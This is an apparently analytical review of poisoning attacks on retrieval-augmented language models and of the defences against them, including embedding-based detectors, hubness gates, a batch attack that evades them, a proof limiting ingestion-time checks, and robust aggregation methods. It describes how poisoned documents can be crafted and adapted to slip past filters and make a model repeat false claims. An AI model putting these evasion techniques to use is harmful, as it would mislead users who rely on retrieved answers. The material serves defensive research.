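Clean embeddings vary more along some directions than others. Documents about medicine, for example, differ greatly along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a shift too small to notice along a high-variation direction is highly unusual along a low-variation one. Euclidean distance can't register this difference because it treats every direction alike.

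In a two-dimensional example, the embeddings of clean texts are centred on (0, 0), with variances of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second (standard deviations of 1 and 0.1).

| Point | Euclidean distance from the centre | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 |

The point (0, 0.5) is closer to the centre than (1, 0) in Euclidean distance. But relative to the spread of the clean texts, it is five standard deviations from the centre, while (1, 0) is only one. If the clean texts follow a bell curve along both axes, 95% of them lie within 2.45 standard deviations of the centre, so a detector with its threshold there flags (0, 0.5) and passes (1, 0).

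The Mahalanobis distance does this in any number of dimensions, including where the directions of greatest and least spread don't line up with the axes. Xian and colleagues score a document with embedding x by the squared form

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_β⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean embedding of the anchor set, a set of clean documents that go with the questions the defender wants to protect. Σ_β is an adjusted version of the anchor set's covariance matrix S, which records how much the embeddings vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ_β divides each shift by the variance in that direction. The defender flags any document that scores above the 95th percentile of the anchor set's own scores.

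The adjustment is necessary because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and a covariance matrix estimated from a limited sample can be unstable or impossible to invert. Xian and colleagues use shrinkage, which mixes in a little of a matrix with the same variance in every direction:

Σ_β = (1 − β) S + (β/d) Tr(S) I

In this formula, d is the number of dimensions, Tr(S) is the total variance, I is the identity matrix and β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the mixing. Too much shrinkage would undo the method. In the two-dimensional example, the distances (the square roots of s) change with β like this:

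| β | Distance of (1, 0) | Distance of (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 4.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.70 |

At β = 1 all directions count equally, and the ranking is the Euclidean one again.

On real embeddings, the choice of β mattered less than this suggests. The detection rate was 99% at β = 0.001 and still between 95% and 98% at β = 0.2. Even mild shrinkage would have hidden poisoned documents that stood out only along a few directions of almost no variance, so they evidently stood out along other directions. Xian and colleagues report detection rates above 98% across the medical combinations, with encoders for which the norm filter had failed. They also filtered out more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's passages.

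These strong results came from several encoders and corpora, but there is less evidence about false positives. The mean, covariance and threshold all come from the anchor documents, so 5% of those documents score above the threshold by construction. New clean documents tend to score higher because the mean and covariance were not fitted to them, and this effect grows with the number of dimensions. The real false-positive rate could therefore be well above 5%, even for documents on the same subjects as the anchor set.

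### DRS and the low-variance directions

The Mahalanobis score can be rewritten as a sum over directions. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the perpendicular directions along which the clean texts vary independently (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix), and let λⱼ be the variance along vⱼ. Without shrinkage,

s(x) = Σⱼ (vⱼ · (x − μ))² / λⱼ

The directions with the smallest λⱼ magnify a shift the most. A related detector, DRS, uses only those. As Kumar and Sahaym describe it, DRS measures how far a document has shifted along the directions in which clean documents vary least. A simple score of this type keeps only some terms of the sum:

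D(x) = Σ_{j ∈ L} (vⱼ · (x − μ))² / λⱼ

where L is the set of low-variance directions. The threshold in DRS is the 99th percentile of scores on clean texts. Its detector and the Mahalanobis one thus rest on the same idea, and differ in whether the high-variance directions get a vote.

Leaving out the other directions can make a poisoned text easier to detect. With 1,024 dimensions and bell-shaped data, the full sum for a clean text averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. A shift of five standard deviations along one direction adds about 25 to the sum, which is within the ordinary variation. Over only 50 directions, the standard deviation is 10, so an extra 25 stands out. However, the detector misses anything unusual outside those 50 directions.

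Low-variance directions are also the hardest to estimate, as Kumar and Sahaym discovered. Their first implementation of DRS used 199 clean documents and an encoder that produces 384 dimensions. With so few documents, at least 186 directions have no measured variance, and any new document will differ from the sample along some of them. The detector flagged 94.5% of the clean medical texts. After they used more documents and corrected a second fault in how they set the threshold, it flagged 3.5%. Shrinkage protects against the problem of too few documents by giving every direction some variance.

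The original evaluation of DRS tested it against PoisonedRAG on medical questions and against attacks on agents, and set its threshold using the same clean texts that defined the directions. Results were much less favourable in an independent test by Kumar and Sahaym, where the corrected version of DRS missed at least 70% of PoisonedRAG-style passages on each of four corpora.

### A laboratory test on five documents

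Practitioners have also taken up the idea. *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, a March 2026 Hacker News post by aminerj, describes a test run on an ordinary computer with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The attack added three documents to a corpus of five. These gave a false figure for a company's finances and presented the true one as a known error. The attack succeeded 95% of the time, even though the model could also see the genuine document.

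The test then covered five defences, one at a time. daily.dev's *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, a summary of the accompanying article, lists them as document cleaning at ingestion, access controls, anomaly detection on embeddings at ingestion, a hardened prompt and output monitoring. Cleaning had no effect. The hardened prompt lowered the attack's success rate from 95% to 85%, and anomaly detection lowered it to 20%. With all five defences together, the rate was 10%. aminerj called the anomaly detector the biggest surprise because it needs no extra model and did better than the three generation-stage defences combined.

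The reduction from 95% to 20% is large, but it is hard to generalise from this setting. Five clean documents are too few to estimate how often the detector would flag legitimate ones. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 runs per condition. If so, the difference between 20% and 10% is two runs.

In the discussion, aminerj described the signal as several documents that arrive together, cluster tightly in embedding space and refer to one another. An attacker who adds a single passage produces none of these signs. The test is therefore better evidence that a clumsy group of poisoned documents stands out than that poisoned passages stand out in general.

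One commenter, nzach, argued that comparing each new text with every stored one would become slower as the collection grew. This is probably the lesser problem, because vector databases are built to find the nearest stored vectors quickly. nzach's other objection, that real collections overlap heavily, is harder to answer. nzach gave the example of an archive of interviews with the software activist Richard Stallman, who repeatedly makes the same point about the name "GNU/Linux". A detector that treats tight clusters as suspicious would flag those harmless passages. nzach suggested scanning the database continuously in the background and asking a language model to judge groups of similar texts.

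Another commenter, diffeomorphism, said that adding three plainly worded documents to a library of five was not an attack and that the system had worked as intended. Others objected that the attacker needs write access. aminerj soundly replied that many systems take in outside documents automatically. Responding to the view that nobody can reliably tell adversarial documents from legitimate ones, aminerj agreed that this is true of their content. But aminerj said it is less true of signals such as clustering and simultaneous arrival, which a defender can check without reading the text.

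aminerj conceded from the start that a corpus of five documents is the best case for the attacker, and said that a mature collection would require proportionally more poison. This overstates how much a larger corpus helps the defender, since PoisonedRAG needed only five passages per question in a corpus of millions. A realistic corpus would change the test mainly by adding far more clean texts that the detector could wrongly flag.

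### Poison that ought to be conspicuous

If unusual content reliably produced unusual embeddings, some kinds of poison should be very easy to find. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*, Källman and Sjödahl (2026) planted hate speech and malicious instructions among documents from Swedish public bodies. These attacks differ from planting false answers, but such text ought to look out of place in a government report.

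The study compared two general-purpose anomaly detectors with classifiers already trained to recognise hate speech or malicious instructions. HDBSCAN groups points into dense clusters and leaves outliers unassigned. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags points that become separated after few splits. The classifiers alone gave the best result, an F1-score of 0.592 for malicious instructions in documents from the Swedish government. The F1-score combines the share of flagged texts that are poisoned with the share of poisoned texts that are flagged, and 1 is perfect. Combining anomaly detection with the classifiers saved time but detected less.

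So text can be obviously out of place to a human reader but still hard to isolate in embedding space. This result is evidence against the general hope that any standard anomaly detector will find whatever doesn't belong in a vector database. It doesn't directly contradict the findings of Xian and colleagues, who used a covariance-aware distance and compared documents with an anchor set for particular questions.

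### Where the supporters' evidence stops

Xian and colleagues claim consistently near-perfect detection, and their results support this for the attacks they tested. Those attacks made no attempt to evade the detector. Every poisoned document in the 225 combinations began with the question, word for word, as black-box PoisonedRAG passages do. The detector may therefore be responding to this way of writing poisoned documents rather than to poisoning in general. The theory explains why a question joined to other text is embedded away from clean documents, but it doesn't settle the matter, because an attacker can also start from a genuine document and change one fact.

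The planted information in the medical tests was also mostly irrelevant to the questions. A document that contains a question about a drug followed by a student's email address is obviously different from a medical textbook, but a false statement about the drug's dose might differ much less. The best available evidence that the method works on relevant claims is its result on PoisonedRAG's own passages, which do contain false answers to their questions, but that result is a single figure of "greater than 95%".

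The researchers also did not test the detector in a complete system to measure how many answers the attacker could still change. A detection rate of 98% would miss one poisoned document in fifty, and a single missed document could be enough for an attack. aminerj measured the effect on answers, but three of the eight documents in that test were poisoned.

The hardest assumption to meet in practice would be the anchor set. A hospital might be able to list the questions it most needs to protect and collect trustworthy documents for each, but a company that indexes the web can't. A detector fitted to existing topics also has no clean examples for a newly approved drug, so the first legitimate page about that drug may be as far from the anchor set as the poisoned passages are.

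## The case that no check at ingestion can be enough

Poison aimed at a question few people ask can look just like the first legitimate pages about a newly approved drug. In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (August 2026), Pathak and Sharma argue that no ingestion-time check based on embeddings can reliably separate the two. They arrived at this argument by attacking a defence they had proposed two months earlier.

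### Hubs and the gate that rejects them

That defence targets hubs, documents that a retriever returns for many unrelated questions. Hubs can arise without any attacker. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point in a dataset appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. Every point has k neighbours, so the average count is always k, but the counts become more uneven as the number of dimensions grows. They measured this with skewness, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and rises when a few points have much higher counts than the rest. For 10,000 random points and k = 5, skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. Across 50 real datasets, the link with dimension was looser but still clear, with a rank correlation of 0.62.

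An attacker can deliberately build a much stronger hub than those that occur naturally. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) slightly changed an image in a search system and made it the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions. The natural hub that ranked first most often did so for only 102.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* scans documents that are already in the corpus, so users can retrieve a hub until the next scan finds it. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, moved the test to the moment a document arrives. Their admission gate uses 5,571 reference questions. For each one, they recorded the similarity score of the tenth-best match in the clean corpus, which a new document has to beat to enter that question's top ten. The document's hub score is the share of reference questions for which it would succeed:

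h(d) = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[ d · qⱼ > τⱼ ]

M is the number of reference questions, d is the document's embedding, qⱼ is the embedding of question j and τⱼ is the score to beat. The gate holds back any document whose hub score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 0.0007, or about four of the 5,571 questions, so that it would hold back 1% of 5,000 ordinary documents.

Hubs easily exceed this. Those built to dominate a single topic ranked in the top ten for about 6.6% of the reference questions, or roughly 370 of them, and the gate caught them all. It held back only 1.1% of genuine overview and definition pages, even though these might be expected to look like hubs. But it did badly on natural hubs, flagging 86% of the 1,000 documents that appeared in the most search results. Users would probably miss those documents if they were held back.

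The June paper set aside attacks on a single question and attacks that use several documents together. The August paper combines the two.

### Ten documents about one question

In the attack, someone adds ten documents that all closely match one question, but each is relevant to too few reference questions for the gate to reject it. When the system retrieved ten documents (k = 10), an average of 9.96 were the attacker's. When the attacker added only three or five documents, all of them were retrieved. The attack also took 9.9 of the ten places in a live index that used the approximate search common in production systems.

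The gate fails because it scores each document separately. A document that enters the top ten for two reference questions scores 2/5,571 whether it arrives alone or with nine others like it, so ten such documents pass as easily as one.

An attacker can target ordinary questions, although questions unlike most of the reference questions are somewhat easier targets. A document whose embedding exactly matched the target question's passed the gate for 60.9% of the questions furthest from the average question and 38.4% of those closest to it. When the exact match failed, a slightly shifted embedding usually passed, typically with a cosine similarity of 0.986 to the target.

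Pathak and Sharma then wrote the ten documents as ordinary text and ran the whole pipeline with Qwen2.5-7B. The planted claim contained a made-up code, so it could not turn up in an answer by chance. The model repeated the claim for 88% of the targeted questions, compared with 0% without the injection. This is good evidence that the attack can get a false claim into the answer, but the test favoured the attacker. All ten retrieved passages made the same claim, no clean passage contradicted them, and the gate was the only defence.

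An obvious response is to compare documents that arrive together. The researchers first added a check for batches of overly similar documents, and it caught the original attack every time. *CleanBase* applies a related idea to stored documents. It links each document to its nearest neighbours, keeps only the unusually strong links and flags groups in which every document is linked to every other.

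The attacker can respond by making the ten documents less alike, since each only has to stay close enough to the question. A second check, for documents that reach the same reference questions, then cut the attacker's places from ten to about 4.5. The attacker kept those places at every achievable false-positive rate up to 10%, and lost them only at a setting that flagged every legitimate single-topic batch. Splitting the corpus across several machines weakens these group checks further, because each machine may receive only one of the ten documents.

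The 88% figure comes from the run without the group checks, and nobody measured how many answers changed when the attacker held only 4.5 of the ten places. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, two poisoned passages among five produced the target answer for 64% to 76% of questions, so 4.5 among ten would probably still produce it for many questions.

### Proposition 1 and its proof

These results concern two particular group checks, and a better one might do what they could not. Proposition 1 applies to every check that decides from the embeddings of the documents arriving together and a fixed set of reference questions. Let A be the distribution of attack batches and B the distribution of legitimate batches of the same size. Call the share of attack batches that a check flags its recall, which is 1 minus its miss rate. Then for every such check,

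recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B)

TV(A, B) is the total variation distance, the largest possible difference between the probabilities that A and B give to the same set of batches. If A(x) and B(x) are the probabilities of a particular batch x, it equals

TV(A, B) = ½ Σₓ |A(x) − B(x)|

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same batch. Suppose, for illustration, that batches come in only three kinds:

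| Kind of batch | Probability if legitimate | Probability if an attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.32 | +0.02 |
| Tight | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.03 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.10, so the distance is 0.05.

To prove the bound, let φ(x) be the probability that a check flags batch x. It can't depend on who sent the batch, because the check has no access to that. Recall is the sum of A(x)φ(x) over all batches and the false-positive rate is the sum of B(x)φ(x), so

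recall − false-positive rate = Σₓ (A(x) − B(x)) φ(x)

Since φ(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the check flags exactly the batches that are more likely under A than under B. In the example, those are the medium and tight batches, and the sum is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. In general, the maximum is the total amount by which A exceeds B on such batches. Because the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1, this equals the total amount by which B exceeds A on the other batches. The maximum is therefore half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the total variation distance. Real embeddings vary continuously, so the same steps apply with integrals in place of sums.

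With a distance of 0.05 and a false-positive rate of 1%, a check catches at most 6% of attacks. The actual share can be lower. In the example, the best check at that false-positive rate flags one tight batch in twenty at random, so it catches 0.23 ÷ 20, or 1.15%, of attacks. A check can catch 90% of attacks at the same false-positive rate only if the distance is at least 0.89.

### The same bound in the dispute over AI-written text

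This inequality is a standard fact about telling any two distributions apart, not just those in RAG, and researchers have argued before over what it means in practice. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used a related bound to argue that detectors of machine-written text must get worse as models imitate people better. That bound limits any detector's AUROC to at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.549 when TV is 0.05.

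*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replied that a detector often has many texts from the same account. If the samples are independent, the distance between a collection of human texts and a collection of AI texts approaches 1 exponentially as the number of samples grows, even when single sentences are nearly indistinguishable.

This reply helps less against poisoning. If an operator could trace twenty independent batches to one sender, a distance of 0.05 per batch could grow to at most 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64. But an attacker interested in one question sends only one batch. Tracing batches to a sender also requires information about their source, which the checks covered by Proposition 1 don't have.

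### What the classifier separated

The proposition matters only if attack batches and legitimate batches are alike. To test this, Pathak and Sharma trained a gradient-boosted classifier, a model that combines many small decision trees, on thousands of batches of both kinds. Its inputs described how similar the documents in a batch were to one another, how spread out the batch was, how many reference questions each document reached, and how close the batch was to those questions.

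The classifier's AUROC was 1.00 for separating attacks from established content, even for the most tightly grouped topics and for niche topics that the reference questions covered thinly. It fell to 0.46 against batches of real documents whose embeddings the researchers had moved to locations where an attack could pass the gate. With the threshold set to flag 1% of all legitimate uploads, including the moved batches, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the moved batches.

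Further tests showed that the classifier's perfect score came from the attacks' position relative to the reference questions. The arrangement of documents within a batch did not help it recognise an attack, so it could not distinguish attacks from legitimate batches in the same position.

There is little evidence for Pathak and Sharma's claim that someone uploading legitimate niche content would produce exactly such batches, though it is plausible for a new drug or a new product. The moved batches are real embeddings shifted to positions that no real document produced. The real niche topics in the same corpus did not resemble the attack, and the classifier separated the two perfectly.

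What matters to an operator is how common the confusing uploads are, and nobody has measured it. Suppose that a check can't distinguish some share of legitimate batches from attacks, but recognises all the others as harmless. It then has to treat the confusing batches and the attacks alike:

| Share of legitimate batches that resemble an attack | Attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate | False-positive rate needed to catch every attack |
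|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 4% | 25% |

If only one upload in 200 looks like this, a person could review them all and the attack would fail. The reported 4.2% fits the last row of the table. If nearly all the false alarms came from the moved batches, as the perfect separation elsewhere suggests, then those batches made up about a quarter (1 ÷ 3.8) of the legitimate test stream. A news archive or a fast-growing product wiki might conceivably take in that many new topics, but a settled collection of medical textbooks surely wouldn't.

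The last row also shows that recall can be low at a strict threshold even when the distance is far from zero. The distance there is 0.75, because flagging every suspicious-looking batch would catch all the attacks but also flag a quarter of legitimate batches. Poor detection at the 1% threshold is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of batch are indistinguishable.

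### A failed classifier doesn't prove the distance is small

Even for the moved batches, the 0.46 can't show that the distance is near zero. Proposition 1 implies that the distance is at least as large as any check's recall minus its false-positive rate. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) uses this relation to estimate the distance from a classifier's accuracy on each of the two groups. For the moved batches, the difference at the reported threshold is 4.2% − 3.8%, so the distance is at least 0.004 but could be far larger.

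How far this kind of estimate falls below the true distance depends on how good the classifier is. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, show that, with equal numbers from each group, the shortfall is exactly twice the amount by which the classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best possible classifier. For example, a classifier that is wrong half the time gives an estimate of 0, but if the best possible one would be wrong only 30% of the time, the true distance is 0.4.

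Pathak and Sharma treat their classifier's failure as a limit on every other check, which would follow only if no better classifier existed. Their classifier was a reasonable choice and had many inputs, but these were summary measurements rather than the embeddings themselves, and they did not include the Mahalanobis distance that Xian and colleagues use. The proof does cover a detector that uses this distance, because φ(x) may depend on any data the defender fixed in advance, including clean documents. No one has tested whether such a detector would do better than the classifier. It would probably flag the moved batches too, since they lie where the defender has few clean documents.

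Another ingestion-time detector shows that a failure can reveal little about the distance between poisoned and clean texts. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, scored each new text by how much its two halves repeated each other and how far it lay from its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. The detector caught 125 of 128 poisoned texts of the kind it was tuned on, but only 4 of 64 (6%) written in another way, and it wrongly refused 65 of 320 clean texts (20%). On the second kind it did worse than guessing because it was looking for the wrong signs, but that result still means the poisoned and clean texts differ. Reversing its decisions would give a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 80%, so on these counts the distance is about 0.14 or more.

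*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) provides more direct evidence that some coordinated poison differs from ordinary content. Lee and Kim generated groups of six passages that supported the same false answer in different words. At one threshold, a filter based on embedding similarity flagged 85.8% of the groups and 1.8% of pairs of clean passages on the same topic. At a looser threshold, it flagged 98.6% of the groups and 12.1% of the clean pairs.

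The clean rates look better than they are, because six passages form 15 pairs. If one similar pair flags a group and the pairs are independent, the stricter threshold would flag about 24% of clean groups of six and the looser one about 86%. The stricter threshold would still put the distance at 0.6 or more, far from zero. But Lee and Kim varied the wording without tuning the passages against this filter. Proposition 1 lets the attacker choose the batches that are hardest to distinguish, so a filter's success before the attacker adapts is only weak evidence against the argument.

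### Five encoders and two corpora

The attack itself is easier to generalise than the claim about distance. Pathak and Sharma rebuilt the experiment with five encoders and measured how many of the ten places the attacker still held after the gate and both group checks:

| Encoder | Dimensions | Single poisoned documents that passed the gate | Places held after all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 384 | 61% | 8.3 |
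| BGE-base | 768 | 74% | 8.7 |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 69% | 8.8 |
| GTE-large | 1,024 | 78% | 7.6 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 9% | 9.3 |

The researchers chose encoders that differ greatly in anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions. The average cosine between two questions ranged from 0.06 for MiniLM-L6 to 0.74 for E5-large. The researchers had credited anisotropy for the gate's success against hubs, because when embeddings point in similar directions, a document that dominates one topic tends to reach questions on other topics too, and the gate detects this. The attack still worked at both ends of the range. With E5-large, the gate stopped 91% of single documents, but the attacker held more places than with any other encoder.

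A second corpus of general web and encyclopaedia text was easier to attack than the original, which covers finance and biomedicine. The share of questions for which an exact match passed the gate rose from 50.6% to 89.9%, and the places held after all checks from 4.5 to 7.8.

The pattern is more stable than the exact figures. The table gives 8.8 places for BGE-large, but the main experiment gave 4.5 with the same encoder. Pathak and Sharma attribute such differences to setting new thresholds for each encoder. When they cut the number of reference questions from 5,570 to 1,114, the attacker's share of the top ten doubled from 44% to 88%. They conclude that more reference questions help but never close the gap, although they give figures only for fewer questions.

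All these repetitions measured how well the attack survived two group checks. None repeated the classifier test, so the evidence for a distance near zero comes mainly from one encoder and one corpus. The classifier test also used batches. Proposition 1 holds for any batch size, including a single passage, but it doesn't establish how large the distance is in that case.

### Checks with more information

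Pathak and Sharma claim in their abstract that the attack defeats every ingestion-time filter. Their proposition covers only checks that use embeddings and reference questions, but an operator can use other information when a document arrives.

A model that reads the documents at ingestion could detect that ten new pages make the same claim and that an established page contradicts it. Embeddings may not preserve that disagreement. Checking the text doesn't necessarily help, though, since the fluent attack documents passed a perplexity filter.

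An operator can also check where documents come from. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, argue that coordinated attacks on the stored memories of AI agents show up in metadata, which content-only defences ignore. But Pathak and Sharma calculated that a rule rejecting every untrusted document would keep false positives to 1% only if the operator already trusted at least 99% of legitimate sources. Xu and colleagues also point to earlier work in which an insider with valid credentials made source checks useless.

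Other information becomes available only once users start asking questions. Ordinary questions about a new drug will retrieve the first legitimate pages about it, whereas few questions besides the target question will retrieve a batch of poisoned texts. Pathak and Sharma built a detector on this difference, and it caught their attack.

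## The case for detection as one layer among several

Pathak and Sharma recommend keeping a lightweight ingestion check for hubs and adding a retrieval monitor, because each catches attacks that the other misses. This is the middle position in the dispute. Outlier checks are worth running, but operators also need a defence that works when a poisoned passage looks like any other page.

A second layer helps most when it misses different poisoned passages from the first. If two layers each miss 20% of poisoned passages and their misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, get past both. If they miss the same passages, 20% still get through. An adaptive attacker looks for text that passes every layer, which pushes the share that gets through towards 20%. So the most useful extra layers rely on something the attacker can't control by rewording a passage.

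### Which questions retrieve a new document

Pathak and Sharma's monitor is based on users' questions and combines two measurements. Recency is the share of a question's top-k results that were added to the corpus within a recent window. Demand concentration is how few different questions retrieve the same group of new documents. Legitimate new pages are as recent as the attack's ten documents, so only demand concentration can be used to distinguish them.

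They injected the attack for 300 target questions and added 300 legitimate uploads on new topics. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught all 300 attacks, whereas their best ingestion-time classifier had caught 4.2%. The detector also flagged none of the 714 ordinary questions that retrieved the legitimate uploads.

That result is striking, but it may rest on a small difference. If each of the 714 questions retrieved one upload, each upload was retrieved by about 2.4 questions on average, compared with one for an attack. A legitimate page on an obscure subject may be retrieved by only one question for weeks, and every new page has only one when the first user asks about it. The test also used the ten-document attack, whereas a single poisoned passage among ten results gives a recency of only 0.1, which many innocent questions would match.

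Pathak and Sharma themselves warn that the signal weakens when the target question is popular. Many people then retrieve the poisoned documents, so the documents look like a legitimate new topic. False answers to popular questions also reach the most users. The signal fades once the documents are older than the recency window, and an attacker might be able to fake demand. To run this monitor, an operator has to log recent questions and ingestion times and track groups of new documents, but this doesn't slow ingestion.

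### RobustRAG: answer separately, then combine

The monitor still depends on recognising poison. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead limits how much any one passage can affect the answer, whatever the passage contains. Its method, RobustRAG, isolates the passages and then aggregates the answers.

The system first splits the k retrieved passages into groups, in the simplest case one passage per group. The model answers the question separately from each group, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. The system then extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't raise its count. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold

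μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings the operator chooses. Finally, the model answers the question again from the surviving keywords alone, without any passages.

Suppose that a system retrieves six passages about the year a bridge opened, with α = 0.4 and β = 2. One clean passage is irrelevant and yields "I don't know". Three clean answers contain 1932, the correct year, and a fourth contains 1930, when construction began. The sixth passage is poisoned. With n = 5, the threshold is 2, and the attacker can add at most 1 to any keyword's count:

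| Keyword | Clean answers containing it | Highest count the attacker can produce | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 3 | 4 | Always |
| 1930 | 1 | 2 | Only if the attacker repeats it |
| 1951 (invented) | 0 | 1 | Never |

An answer can't reach the final step unless a clean passage supports it. The attacker can at most add 1930 to the list, and the model then has to choose between two years.

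Keyword counting suits short answers. For longer ones, Xiang and colleagues add up the groups' probabilities for each candidate next word. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a single poisoned group can add at most 1 to any word's total. When the top two totals are close, the system uses the word the model would have chosen without any retrieved text.

### What the certificate guarantees

Because the attacker's options at the final step are finite, Xiang and colleagues can check all of them. For each test question, their procedure lists every set of keywords the attacker could cause to survive, generates the answer for each set and records the worst score, τ. Formally, the defence is τ-robust for a question if

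M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ the attacker can cause

where a is the correct answer and M scores a response, for example 1 if correct and 0 if not. The guarantee covers any text in any ranking position, from an attacker who knows the whole system. If more than 15 keywords are within the attacker's control, there are too many combinations to check, and the procedure records a score of 0.

The main tests allowed one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a benchmark of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Its certified accuracy, the share of questions for which no single injected passage could have prevented a correct answer, was 38%. The other 62% have no such guarantee, though attacks on them may still fail. RobustRAG cut the success rate of actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, from over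 90% to about 10%.

This is stronger evidence than a detection rate because it doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers thought to try. But it is still a laboratory measurement. The procedure needs the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean, and an operator has neither when a user asks something new. The operator has to assume that live questions resemble those in the benchmark.

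The guarantee also requires useful clean passages to outnumber malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues defend this assumption for web search because an attacker is unlikely to take over all the top results of a trusted search engine. The assumption is much less safe for a corpus that accepts uploads. PoisonedRAG's standard attack fills all five retrieval slots, and Pathak and Sharma's fills all ten. Clean passages also count only if they contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that most questions had at most two such passages, so two poisoned passages would usually be enough to break the condition.

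An outlier check could help here even if it can't stop the attack alone. In Pathak and Sharma's main experiment, group checks cut the attacker's places from ten to about 4.5, which would leave clean passages with a slight majority. But not all of the clean passages would contain the answer, and the attacker kept most of the places in their tests across encoders. Pathak and Sharma didn't test the checks together with RobustRAG.

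Isolation also has drawbacks. With ten passages in groups of one, the model runs eleven times per question. Larger groups require fewer runs and give each answer more context, but if the ten passages are split into two groups and one group is poisoned, there is one clean answer against one poisoned answer. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, object that the method assumes each relevant document can answer the question alone. That assumption fails for questions like those in HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles.

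### PRA-RAG: a majority in embedding space

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, tried to keep a guarantee while running the model only once. Their system retrieves K passages and forms every subset of n, so K = 8 and n = 3 gives 56 subsets. It joins the embeddings in each subset into one long vector and measures the angles between these vectors. It picks the subset at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the subsets. The model receives an average of the chosen embeddings, weighted by their similarity to the question.

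This is close to a set-level outlier filter, since subsets that contain an unusual passage should lie away from the majority. But it doesn't need a threshold for what counts as unusual.

Tan and colleagues compared the two methods using PoisonedRAG passages, with a fifth of the retrieved passages poisoned. These are the results for Vicuna-7B:

| Benchmark | Clean accuracy, no defence | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG | Attack success, no defence | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
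|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 48% | 53% | 45% | 8% | 1% |
| MS-MARCO | 73% | 59% | 63% | 33% | 7% | 1% |
| HotpotQA | 55% | 44% | 50% | 43% | 10% | 0% |

Both defences work against this attack, but both noticeably reduce accuracy when there is no attack. RobustRAG lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 19 percentage points, but the loss depends heavily on the model. With Mistral-7B, RobustRAG's accuracy without an attack was slightly higher than ordinary RAG's on all three benchmarks, but the attack still succeeded 24% of the time on HotpotQA. PRA-RAG was much faster than RobustRAG, taking 6 seconds per Natural Questions query instead of 27.

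PRA-RAG's certificate is much weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits how far poisoning can move the chosen embedding but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. For PoisonedRAG, the average limit ranged from 0.93 to 1.91 radians, or about 53° to 109°, depending on the model and benchmark. If one of three equal-length embeddings is replaced with one perpendicular to it, the cosine between the old and new joined vectors is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, an angle of 48°. Even the tightest limit therefore allows one of the three chosen passages to be completely unrelated. A poisoned passage on the right subject would move the vector less.

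The guarantee also holds only if more than half of the subsets are free of poison. With eight passages and subsets of three, one poisoned passage leaves 35 of the 56 subsets clean, but two leave only 20. For subsets of this size, the poisoned share has to stay below roughly a fifth, which is far stricter than requiring a majority of clean passages. PRA-RAG's low attack success rates are good evidence that it handles existing attacks, but the certificate adds little to that evidence.

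### Changing how the retriever ranks

Other defences try to keep poisoned passages out of the top-k without deciding whether each one is an outlier. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested hybrid retrieval, which many systems already use because it improves search. It combines embedding similarity with BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by the words they share with a query:

score(q, d) = α v(q, d) + (1 − α) b(q, d)

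Here v is the embedding similarity and b is the keyword score, both rescaled to between 0 and 1, and α sets the balance between them. The attack planted pairs of documents that together delivered malicious instructions, rather than a false answer. In a corpus of 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a forum for security professionals, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks (38%) when the system used embeddings alone. With hybrid retrieval, none of the 50 attacks got both documents into the top five at any of the three values of α.

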